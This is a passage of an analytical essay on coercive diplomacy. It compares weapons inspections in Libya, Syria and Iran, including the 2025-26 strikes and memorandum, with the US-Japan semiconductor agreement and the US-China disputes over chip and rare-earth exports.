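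Jentleson and Whytock divide American pressure on Libya into three phases. From 1981 to 1988 the Reagan administration used sanctions and, in April 1986, air strikes. It said it wanted Gaddafi to change his policies, but CIA analysts had concluded in a 1984 assessment that only his fall would produce lasting change. Washington offered him nothing for complying and had little support from its allies. From 1989 to 1998 it relied more on multilateral sanctions. From 1999 it let Britain help with the talks and offered terms that Gaddafi could accept without losing power: a change of policy in return for restored relations.

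Ndzana Ndzana (2024), in *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics*, compares Libya with Iran and South Africa. He thinks the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war partly persuaded Gaddafi to give up his nuclear programme, and he gives weight to the combination of pressure that threatened the regime's survival and a credible reward. He notes that Libya allowed no official debate on foreign policy. Gaddafi therefore had no legislature to win over, and few officials could have blocked him afterwards.

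Sanctions and talks explain well why Libya wanted a bargain, but less well why it gave up its nuclear programme when it did, since it had kept buying nuclear equipment throughout the Lockerbie negotiations. Fear of sharing Saddam's fate and the capture of the centrifuge parts probably determined the timing. Libya's declaration was incomplete, although Jakobsen counts the case as a lasting success.

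Libya had destroyed about half of its mustard agent by early 2011, before the uprising began. After Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities declared mustard agent that he had concealed, some of it in several hundred artillery shells. They finished destroying the mustard in 2014, and a ship took the last chemical ingredients abroad in 2016.

### What Gaddafi's fall did to later promises

NATO aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's forces in March 2011, and rebels killed him in October. The governments that attacked him had been among those that welcomed him back after 2003. They could argue that they had broken no promise, because the bargain over his weapons did not protect him against a revolt and the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians from his troops.

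Other rulers had little reason to care about that distinction. In terms of the earlier model, Libya's fate raised both the risk of further demands and the loss a leader might suffer from them. North Korea's foreign ministry said that March that disarming Libya had been preparation for invading it. In 2018 US national security adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament, and Pyongyang objected angrily. President Trump further weakened the assurance by suggesting that Kim Jong Un might meet the same end as Gaddafi if he did not make a deal.

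Libya's example can only have reinforced North Korea's choice to build nuclear weapons, since it had already tested devices in 2006 and 2009. Keeping the Libyan programme would not necessarily have saved Gaddafi either. In 2003 he was years away from a bomb, and many of his centrifuge parts were still in their crates. He therefore had less to lose by giving up the programme than a ruler with a working weapon would.

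### Syria's declaration, 2013–2024

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Counts of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. President Obama threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad, which denied responsibility. Obama had little support at home, and Britain's parliament had voted against taking part. But the demand was limited, since Assad could give up his chemical weapons and keep fighting the civil war. His ally Russia helped design the deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and the Security Council endorsed a disarmament plan in Resolution 2118 on 27 September.

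Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It missed several deadlines, but the last of the chemicals due for removal left by sea in June 2014 without the United States having to carry out an air strike. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records the destruction of all the chemicals and all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

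Syria's declaration was false. From 2014, OPCW specialists identified 26 problems with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syrian forces also began dropping chlorine from helicopters in 2014, before the removals had finished. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, so the plan left it in the country, although the Convention forbids its use as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people.

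Inspectors still had some access in Syria, so enforcement failed mainly at resolving disputes and imposing penalties. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held Syria responsible for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in 2017. American missiles struck a Syrian airbase that April, and American, British and French forces hit other sites a year later after a chlorine attack on Douma. The strikes punished particular attacks but did not get Syria to declare its weapons honestly. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding questions, but Syria did neither. The next year the member states took away its voting rights, an unprecedented step according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*.

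Each of these penalties threatened Assad less than the prospect of strikes had in 2013. By then Russian aircraft were protecting his government, and admitting to hidden sarin would have given investigators evidence of his crimes.

### Inspectors after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and inspectors started visiting suspected sites the following March. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. The new government invited inspectors in, handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and let them interview former weapons experts. Its representative told the Security Council that by June it had arranged 32 site visits and supplied more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

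In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs of the type Assad's forces used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta. It also reported ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, according to *سورية* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site عرب 48. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

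The munitions that Syria then began to destroy were empty. They fall under the Convention's category three, which ThePrint explains as unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. They are strong evidence of concealment but do not show how much sarin Assad had kept. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014, and in early November identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In the June debate that the United Nations summarised, Russia's representative urged others to "cool their ardour" until someone had checked the findings without political bias.

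Inspections in Syria have been difficult even though the government is willing. Fighting in the region forced inspectors to leave on 17 March 2026. The United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records Syria's envoy complaining that Israeli attacks had sometimes stopped inspections completely. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site before inspectors could examine them, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible.

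OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although Syria had not yet resolved every question. Disclosure had carried a risk of prosecution for Assad, but his successors could use it to prosecute his officials. They had already detained 18 people connected with the programme.

### What inspectors removed and what they missed

| Country | Verified removal or destruction | What the target hid | Inspectors' access |
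|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 33,000 guns and 87,000 machine guns | Training, staff work, and arms development abroad | 1920–27, largely interrupted in 1923 |
| Iraq | 48 missiles, over 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of agents | The biological programme until 1995, and many documents | 1991–98, then under four months in 2002–03 |
| Libya | Nuclear equipment, over 3,500 empty bombs, and eventually all declared mustard agent | Some mustard agent and filled shells | From 2004, interrupted by the 2011 war |
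| Syria | All removed chemicals from a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes, and 27 production facilities | Sarin ingredients, munitions and at least one production facility | From 2013, limited until Assad fell |

In each country, inspectors eliminated much of what the target could have used immediately. Syria killed people with weapons it had concealed, but no later chemical attack there killed as many as the one on Ghouta. Iraq did not rebuild its stockpiles during the four years without inspectors, while sanctions and the threat of bombing remained. Germany rearmed openly in 1935, after the Allies had lost interest in imposing penalties.

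The length of inspectors' access is a poor measure of their success. Blix's inspectors had less than four months in Iraq, which had no stockpiles to find, while the OPCW worked on Syria's declaration for more than a decade before it reached the hidden munitions. Access to the right people and papers mattered more, and a frightened government guards those most closely. In Iraq, Libya and Syria, the fullest account of the weapons came only after the ruler who had hidden them fell. This biases the evidence, because a government that hides weapons well and stays in power is hard to distinguish from one that has complied.

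## Iran: inspections before and after the bombing

Until June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. Israel and the United States then bombed the most important ones, and Iran did not let inspectors back into them. A second, longer war began in February 2026 and led to a June memorandum that promised sixty days of nuclear talks. But by early December Iran had accepted no new limits and still had not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

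### The 2015 agreement

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

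Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while the sanctions grew. The pressure became severe in 2012, when the United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iranian oil payments and the European Union stopped buying the oil. Iran's exports fell by more than half, which gave it a reason to bargain. But the talks advanced only after American officials, meeting Iranians secretly in Oman, reduced their demands to terms Iran could accept, indicating that it could keep some enrichment. Iranians also elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013, who had promised to end the country's isolation.

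Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, both for fifteen years. It shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia. Inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment plant daily. They also monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, which made it harder for Iran to supply a secret plant. A dispute over access to an undeclared site could last at most 24 days. Five votes on an eight-member commission could settle it, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block access. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had no comparable way to resolve access disputes. If Iran cheated, a single Western government could bring back the UN sanctions without facing a veto.

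President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and armed allies. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It ended the additional inspections in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. Because the United States stopped keeping its side first, Iran's later conduct is weak evidence of whether the agreement could have lasted.

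### The strikes of June 2025 and the Cairo framework

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) separately requires Iran to have a safeguards agreement, which obliges it to let the IAEA account for its nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of that agreement because for years it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

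The IAEA stopped inspecting as soon as the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. Iran then chose to keep the inspections suspended when its president signed a law on 2 July halting cooperation with the agency. These dates come from an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

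Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a framework in Cairo on 9 September 2025 for resuming inspections, and within a day they were describing it differently. According to AFP's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025), Grossi told his board that it covered every installation in Iran and required reports on the bombed ones and the material in them. Araghchi said it "does not create access". In his view, Iran would first submit reports, and the two sides would then negotiate what kind of access to allow. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the framework set a procedure for inspections but no date.

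Araghchi had also warned that Iran would end its cooperation if UN sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany had already begun the process of restoring them, and the sanctions came back at the end of September. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo framework was void, before any inspector had entered a bombed site under it.

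### War and the June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear facilities again. Iran struck back at targets including Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. Arab News' *Can the US force Iran into a deal through economic pressure alone?* cites a Pentagon estimate that the blockade had cost Iran $4.8 billion in oil revenue by 1 May. Unlike Japan in 1853 or Korea in 1876, Iran could seriously harm the country coercing it, and by June both governments wanted relief.

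Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated talks on a memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had allowed the signing despite holding a "different view" of what the memorandum should contain (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The text in Axios' *READ* (2026), dictated to reporters by an American official, has fourteen paragraphs that divide roughly as follows.

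| Subject | To begin at once | Left for a final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | A permanent end to military operations | Confirmation of that end |
| Shipping | Iran arranges free passage through Hormuz for 60 days; the United States lifts its blockade within 30 | American forces leave the area around Iran |
| Money | Waivers for Iranian oil sales; access to frozen funds, by procedures still to be agreed | An end to all sanctions, and a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion |
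| Nuclear programme | Iran reaffirms that it will not build weapons and keeps its programme as it is | Dilution of the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the future of enrichment |

Most of what Iran wanted quickly was in the first column, and most of what the United States had fought for was in the second. *'Iran just basically put its wish list into this'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) makes the same point about the stockpile and enrichment. American officials defended the order of events. One, quoted in *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*, said the Iranians had conceded that "they wouldn't get any money unless they performed". That may have been true of the frozen funds, but the Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August.

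According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Iran could excavate its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and dilute ("down-blend") it to below 5 percent by mixing it with less enriched material. This would remove the near-term danger. Iran could then store the diluted uranium above ground under continuous monitoring, sell it or send it to a fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

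### Whether the memorandum required inspections

A week after the signing, the parties were arguing about whether inspectors could return. Grossi pointed out that both presidents had signed a text placing the work under IAEA supervision. "Obviously, to do that, we will have to inspect," he said (Los Angeles Times, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*). Vice President JD Vance said talks on inspections would take place that week. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that there was no plan for access to the bombed facilities, and that any decision would come only with a final agreement and after practical steps to end sanctions.

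The text favours Iran on the timing. It gives the IAEA no role except to supervise dilution, and the two sides had yet to negotiate how and when that would happen. It also requires Iran to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, which in June 2026 meant that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. Before the signing, Axios' *What's in the Iran deal Trump says he's ready to sign* (2026) reported that nuclear steps depended on a further deal. Grossi was right that nobody could supervise dilution without inspecting, but he conceded that the exact date was "not essential".

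Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors, with or without the memorandum. A few days before the signing, the IAEA's board had passed a resolution demanding access and information about the uranium. Iran rejected it, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative*, 2026). The memorandum left inspections to a later deal, which in practice let Iran bargain over an obligation it already had.

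### How the sixty days ended

American and Iranian teams met in Switzerland on 21–22 June and in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. Vance reported good progress on nuclear matters after the first meeting. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the Americans had stated their positions but nobody had discussed details. In August he said that Iran had "not entered into any negotiations", according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). His two statements are consistent if the summer meetings concerned only how to carry out the memorandum. Under its thirteenth paragraph, talks on a final deal could start only once the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait, the end of the blockade and the financial relief were under way.

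They did not last long. The United States opened a shipping lane through Hormuz outside Iranian management, which Iran called a violation. The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* traces the breakdown to this lane. Iran fired on ships that used it, and the United States bombed southern Iran. Washington cancelled the oil waivers and reimposed the blockade on 14 July, and its heaviest strikes continued until late that month. Boxerman reports in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that Trump twice considered a larger offensive but drew back after appeals from Gulf allies and warnings about munitions stocks.

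The memorandum expired on 17 August without an extension. By then Iran had raised its terms. On 8 August it demanded war reparations and the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran as conditions for opening the strait, although in June it had accepted that a withdrawal would follow a final deal. The sixty-day limit did little to hurry either government, since each thought a delay would hurt the other more, Iran because of the American midterm elections and Trump because of Iran's economy.

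### From the Security Council referral to December

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association expected no action to follow (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The same step in 2006 had led to sanctions. Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, and Araghchi held indirect talks in New York with the American envoy, Steve Witkoff.

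In the autumn Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iran's "strength and victory". Araghchi welcomed it on 31 October but saw no need for a meeting. Days later the Republicans lost the Senate, which Vance blamed on the war. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

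The IAEA circulated its next report the following day. Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work, and he proposed "gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor, which burns Russian fuel, but had learned nothing about Iran's other declared facilities. Two days later, Gharibabadi rejected the proposal, saying inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over.

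Iran, China and Russia told the IAEA board on 18 November that inspections could fully resume only after "credible assurances" that the attacks and threats would not recur, according to a statement quoted by Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar (*Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*). The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Meanwhile, American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Iranian drones flew at Bahrain. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) cites a CBS News report of 20 November that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive.

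By the end of November Iran was refusing to negotiate as well as to carry out its obligations. The speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, who had led the talks on the memorandum, said there would be no negotiations until the United States met seven conditions. The conditions include an end to the blockade, relief from sanctions and a formal declaration that the war is over, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Araghchi said on 29 November that there was no progress to report. On 1 December a Qatari official said that mediators were still in contact with all parties, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

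### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the first attack began. Nearly every account of Iran's programme gives this figure. The agency calculated it by adding about four weeks of estimated production to its mid-May figure of 408.6 kg. Nobody outside Iran has measured the stock since. Libnanews (2026) warns against reading the figure as a current inventory. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it. The agency has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

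The IAEA estimates that about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent could, if enriched further, supply one bomb, so Iran's estimated 440.9 kg could supply about ten. Small discrepancies therefore matter. If inspectors returned and weighed 400 kg, the estimate might have been wrong, the missing 40.9 kg might have been lost in the bombing, or it might still exist and be almost enough for a bomb. Inspectors would need operating records and samples from the ruins to tell which, and this becomes harder the longer they wait.

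The physical damage is much better documented. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since the strikes (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Satellites can show a collapsed roof or a new road, but they can't count cylinders of uranium in a tunnel, and Iran can move the cylinders by truck. Trump's claim that the strikes "obliterated" the programme may therefore be nearly true of the known plants, but it doesn't establish what happened to the uranium.

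Inspectors have never visited the enrichment plant that Iran declared at the Isfahan nuclear complex on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, but the attack prevented the visit, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is, whether it survived or whether it contains uranium. The November report also noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran probably keeps much of its most enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears that Iran is taking uranium to the new plant. The traffic may have an innocent explanation, and an inspector could probably find out in a day.

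### Concessions or refusal

Supporters of the strikes can point first to the halt in enrichment. Iran was enriching to 60 percent in early June 2025, and a year later both Iran and the IAEA said it was not enriching at all. Sanctions had not achieved that in almost twenty years. But the halt was mostly an effect of brute force, since destroying centrifuges stops them without Iran's agreement. It will last only until Iran rebuilds, or until someone finds it has enriched elsewhere.

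The evidence for coerced concessions is weaker. In the memorandum Iran accepted dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum treatment for its stockpile, and Davenport reports that it was open to suspending enrichment for some years. The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks* reports an official's claim that Iran came close to a nuclear compromise in its talks with Vance. But the United States also made concessions. Trump had demanded a permanent end to enrichment but suggested in June that he would accept a fifteen-year halt, and he stopped insisting that the dilution take place abroad. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, adds that Iran had offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium before the war. If that is right, the war got Iran to sign a commitment to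 do something it had already offered, and Iran never carried it out.

Critics of the strikes first point out that inspectors who had visited Iranian facilities almost daily now see only one reactor. Military action followed critical IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, so Iran has reason to see an inspection report as a prelude to an attack. Gharibabadi suggested that the agency wanted to enter the bombed sites to learn how well American weapons had worked. The State Department has also offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Tehran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Iraq made similar complaints in the 1990s, some of which were true.

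In terms of the earlier model, the bombing made American threats thoroughly believable but American assurances almost worthless. Araghchi noted that fighting resumed fifteen days after the June agreement, and Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* quotes him asking what use a new agreement would be if war followed two months later. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Another air strike doesn't solve this commitment problem, because each government is demanding that the other commit first.

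The critics' case also has a weakness. Iran had cut back inspections in 2021 and was already in breach on 12 June 2025, before the bombing began. It also gave no access to the damaged sites in the eight months between the two wars, even during the roughly ten weeks when the Cairo framework was in force. Sanctions and a board resolution ended that framework. Iran may be refusing access because it fears attack, or it may be using that fear as an excuse because it has something to hide, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

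### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a count of the uranium. If inspectors found nearly all of it where it was in June 2025, the loss of access would have done less harm than critics fear, although the strikes would have left the most dangerous material intact. If a large part had gone to a secret site, giving up inspections for a halt in enrichment would look like a bad trade. Inspectors would also need to count centrifuges, because Iran has made them without IAEA monitoring since 2021 and a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment.

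Iran's written offers from before 28 February 2026 would help test the diplomatic claim. Historians could compare them with the memorandum clause by clause to see whether the war led Iran to accept anything it wouldn't have accepted before.

The dispute over motive is harder to settle, because only a change in Iran's situation would test it. If the strikes and the blockade stopped for many months and Iran then opened Isfahan, that would support its claim that the threat was the obstacle. If Iran still refused access, the claim would look like a pretext. Grossi's gradual measures would allow a smaller version of the same test. Iran could hand over the design of the undamaged part of its programme, beginning with the location of the Isfahan plant, without letting anyone into a bombed building. But an air force would also need that location to attack the plant, so even this step depends on an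 assurance against attack that Iran has little reason to believe.

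## Economic pressure for access to technology: chips and rare earths

The United States combined economic pressure on Iran with bombing, but large trading partners more often pressure each other by taxing or withholding goods. In 1987 the United States imposed tariffs on Japan to get Japanese factories to use more foreign computer chips, and foreign firms eventually sold more chips there than the United States had asked for. In 2025 the United States was withholding advanced AI chips from China, and China was restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The two countries have agreed to a series of truces, the latest for two months.

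### How withholding differs from threatening force

Withholding goods harms both sides as soon as it starts, whereas a naval threat that succeeds without any firing costs the coercer little beyond the fleet's upkeep. The target goes without the goods, while the coercer's own companies lose customers or pay more for supplies and may lobby their government to stop.

The target can also look for substitutes. Suppose it loses L in the first year, and each year replaces a share s of whatever it still lacks. If it never gives in, then

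total loss from holding out = L ÷ s

If L is 12 and the target can replace a quarter of the remaining shortfall each year, it will lose a total of 48. If it can replace half, it will lose 24. A target that would lose 30 by complying therefore gives in only when substitution is slow. These numbers are illustrative and leave out what the target spends on developing substitutes. Some targets also take substitutes by force. Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

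### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

In the early 1980s, American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and complained that they themselves sold little in Japan. Japanese firms had captured 70 percent of the market for the latest memory chips by the end of 1981. Tokyo had abolished its formal quotas in 1975, but the American share of the Japanese market hardly changed, partly because Japan's big electronics companies made many of their own chips and bought others from one another. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, considers the complaint about access weak because the industry could not identify any current government barrier. He had worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, where economists doubted the case at the time.

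Washington had strong leverage in the 1986 chip talks with Japan because its dumping duties would take effect almost automatically without a settlement by the end of July. Preliminary estimates put the duties on one type of memory chip as high as 188 percent. An American negotiator also told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate over market access, apparently as a bluff. The two sides settled shortly before midnight on 30 July.

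In the public text, Japan promised to prevent dumping and to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. The 20 percent figure appeared only in a secret side letter, in which Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Japan said it believed this "can be realized", but later denied that it had guaranteed anything. The United States treated the figure as a commitment but could not publish the letter to prove it.

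The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had made promises on behalf of companies it could not command, much as the shogunate had signed treaties that Chōshū would not observe. MITI could delay export licences and issue guidance, but some firms ignored the guidance. The CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling memory chips in Hong Kong below the agreed prices, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. In his announcement of 27 March 1987, President Reagan blamed Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement (Reagan Library, 1987).

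On 17 April 1987, Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials had mostly chosen goods that Americans could easily buy elsewhere, which reduced the cost to the United States. Japanese firms began to follow MITI's directives more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased that they could use the tariffs to argue for compliance. By November the dumping had stopped, and Reagan lifted the tariffs on $135 million of goods. In his *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade* (1987), he said that Japan had made the agreement under threat of retaliation and complied with it after the United States retaliated. He kept the other tariffs because foreign firms still had too little access to the Japanese market.

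The end of dumping raised costs for American computer makers. The price of a common memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, mainly because demand surged but also because MITI had made firms cut production. Japanese producers earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of memory chips alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised other computer companies to oppose the floor, and the two governments dropped it when they renewed the agreement in June 1991.

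### Why the foreign share rose

Foreign firms had 8.5 percent of the Japanese chip market just before the 1986 agreement, and 13.4 percent in early 1991, after nearly four years of tariffs. The two governments calculated this share differently. At about that time, Tech Monitor put it at 13.1 percent by the American method and 17.9 percent by the Japanese one.

The 1991 renewal moved the 20 percent figure into the public text, with a new deadline of the end of 1992. The governments added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In return, Washington lifted the remaining tariffs. The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992. After it fell to about 18 percent in mid-1993, the American trade representative demanded emergency talks. By 1996 the share was 31 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Reach Accord on a New Semiconductor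 Trade Agreement* (1996).

The share rose fastest after the tariffs ended, so the tariffs alone cannot explain the increase. But American pressure continued, and the industry was still threatening to seek sanctions in 1992. Irwin gives some credit to MITI, which surveyed companies about their purchasing plans, and to American firms that had expanded their operations in Japan. He also thinks a weak Japanese economy helped the share reach 20 percent. He found little support in the sales figures for two other market explanations: that Japanese buyers had come to want the kinds of chips Americans made best, and that Intel's new microprocessors had driven the growth. Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese privately agreed the share would have been lower without the agreement.

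Pressure therefore probably started the rise. It is a less convincing explanation for what happened after 1993, because a 20 percent target gave buyers no reason to go as high as 31 percent.

Japan refused another market-access target when its semiconductor agreement with the United States expired in July 1996. The Japanese government's position was that the arrangement had "completed its role" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *THE JAPAN-U.S. SEMICONDUCTOR ARRENGEMENT*). The replacement set no target and left the two countries' industry associations to collect the figures. American officials said they no longer needed a target, but analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the new World Trade Organization had prevented Washington from using unilateral sanctions as it had in 1987. Bartl, in *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, had already argued that sanctions would have only a limited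 effect on Japan by the time of the renewal.

The semiconductor agreement does well on the earlier tests of durability. Foreign sales kept growing without new tariffs, and the two governments replaced the agreement by consent. Japan was also an ally that relied on the United States for defence, so it had reasons to settle that had nothing to do with chips.

### Chip controls and rare-earth controls

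The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to keep them out of Chinese military and AI projects. It asked for nothing in return, so the restrictions were not coercion at first. The chips became part of the bargaining after China restricted its own exports.

China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths and has 85 percent of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The two countries agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, and negotiated again in London in June after the United States complained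 that China was slow to issue the licences.

In April the United States had also blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed this decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to the deal over rare-earth magnets.

The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist. On 9 October China announced controls on products made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

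Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Each government agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year, and Trump halved a 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls And What It Means* (2025) lists only the October rare-earth orders as suspended, so the April licensing system stayed in place. The United States continued to withhold Nvidia's most advanced chips. Each side had used its leverage mainly to reverse the other's latest measures.

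### Permission to sell and actual shipments

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and each chip had to pass independent tests in the United States. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the country.

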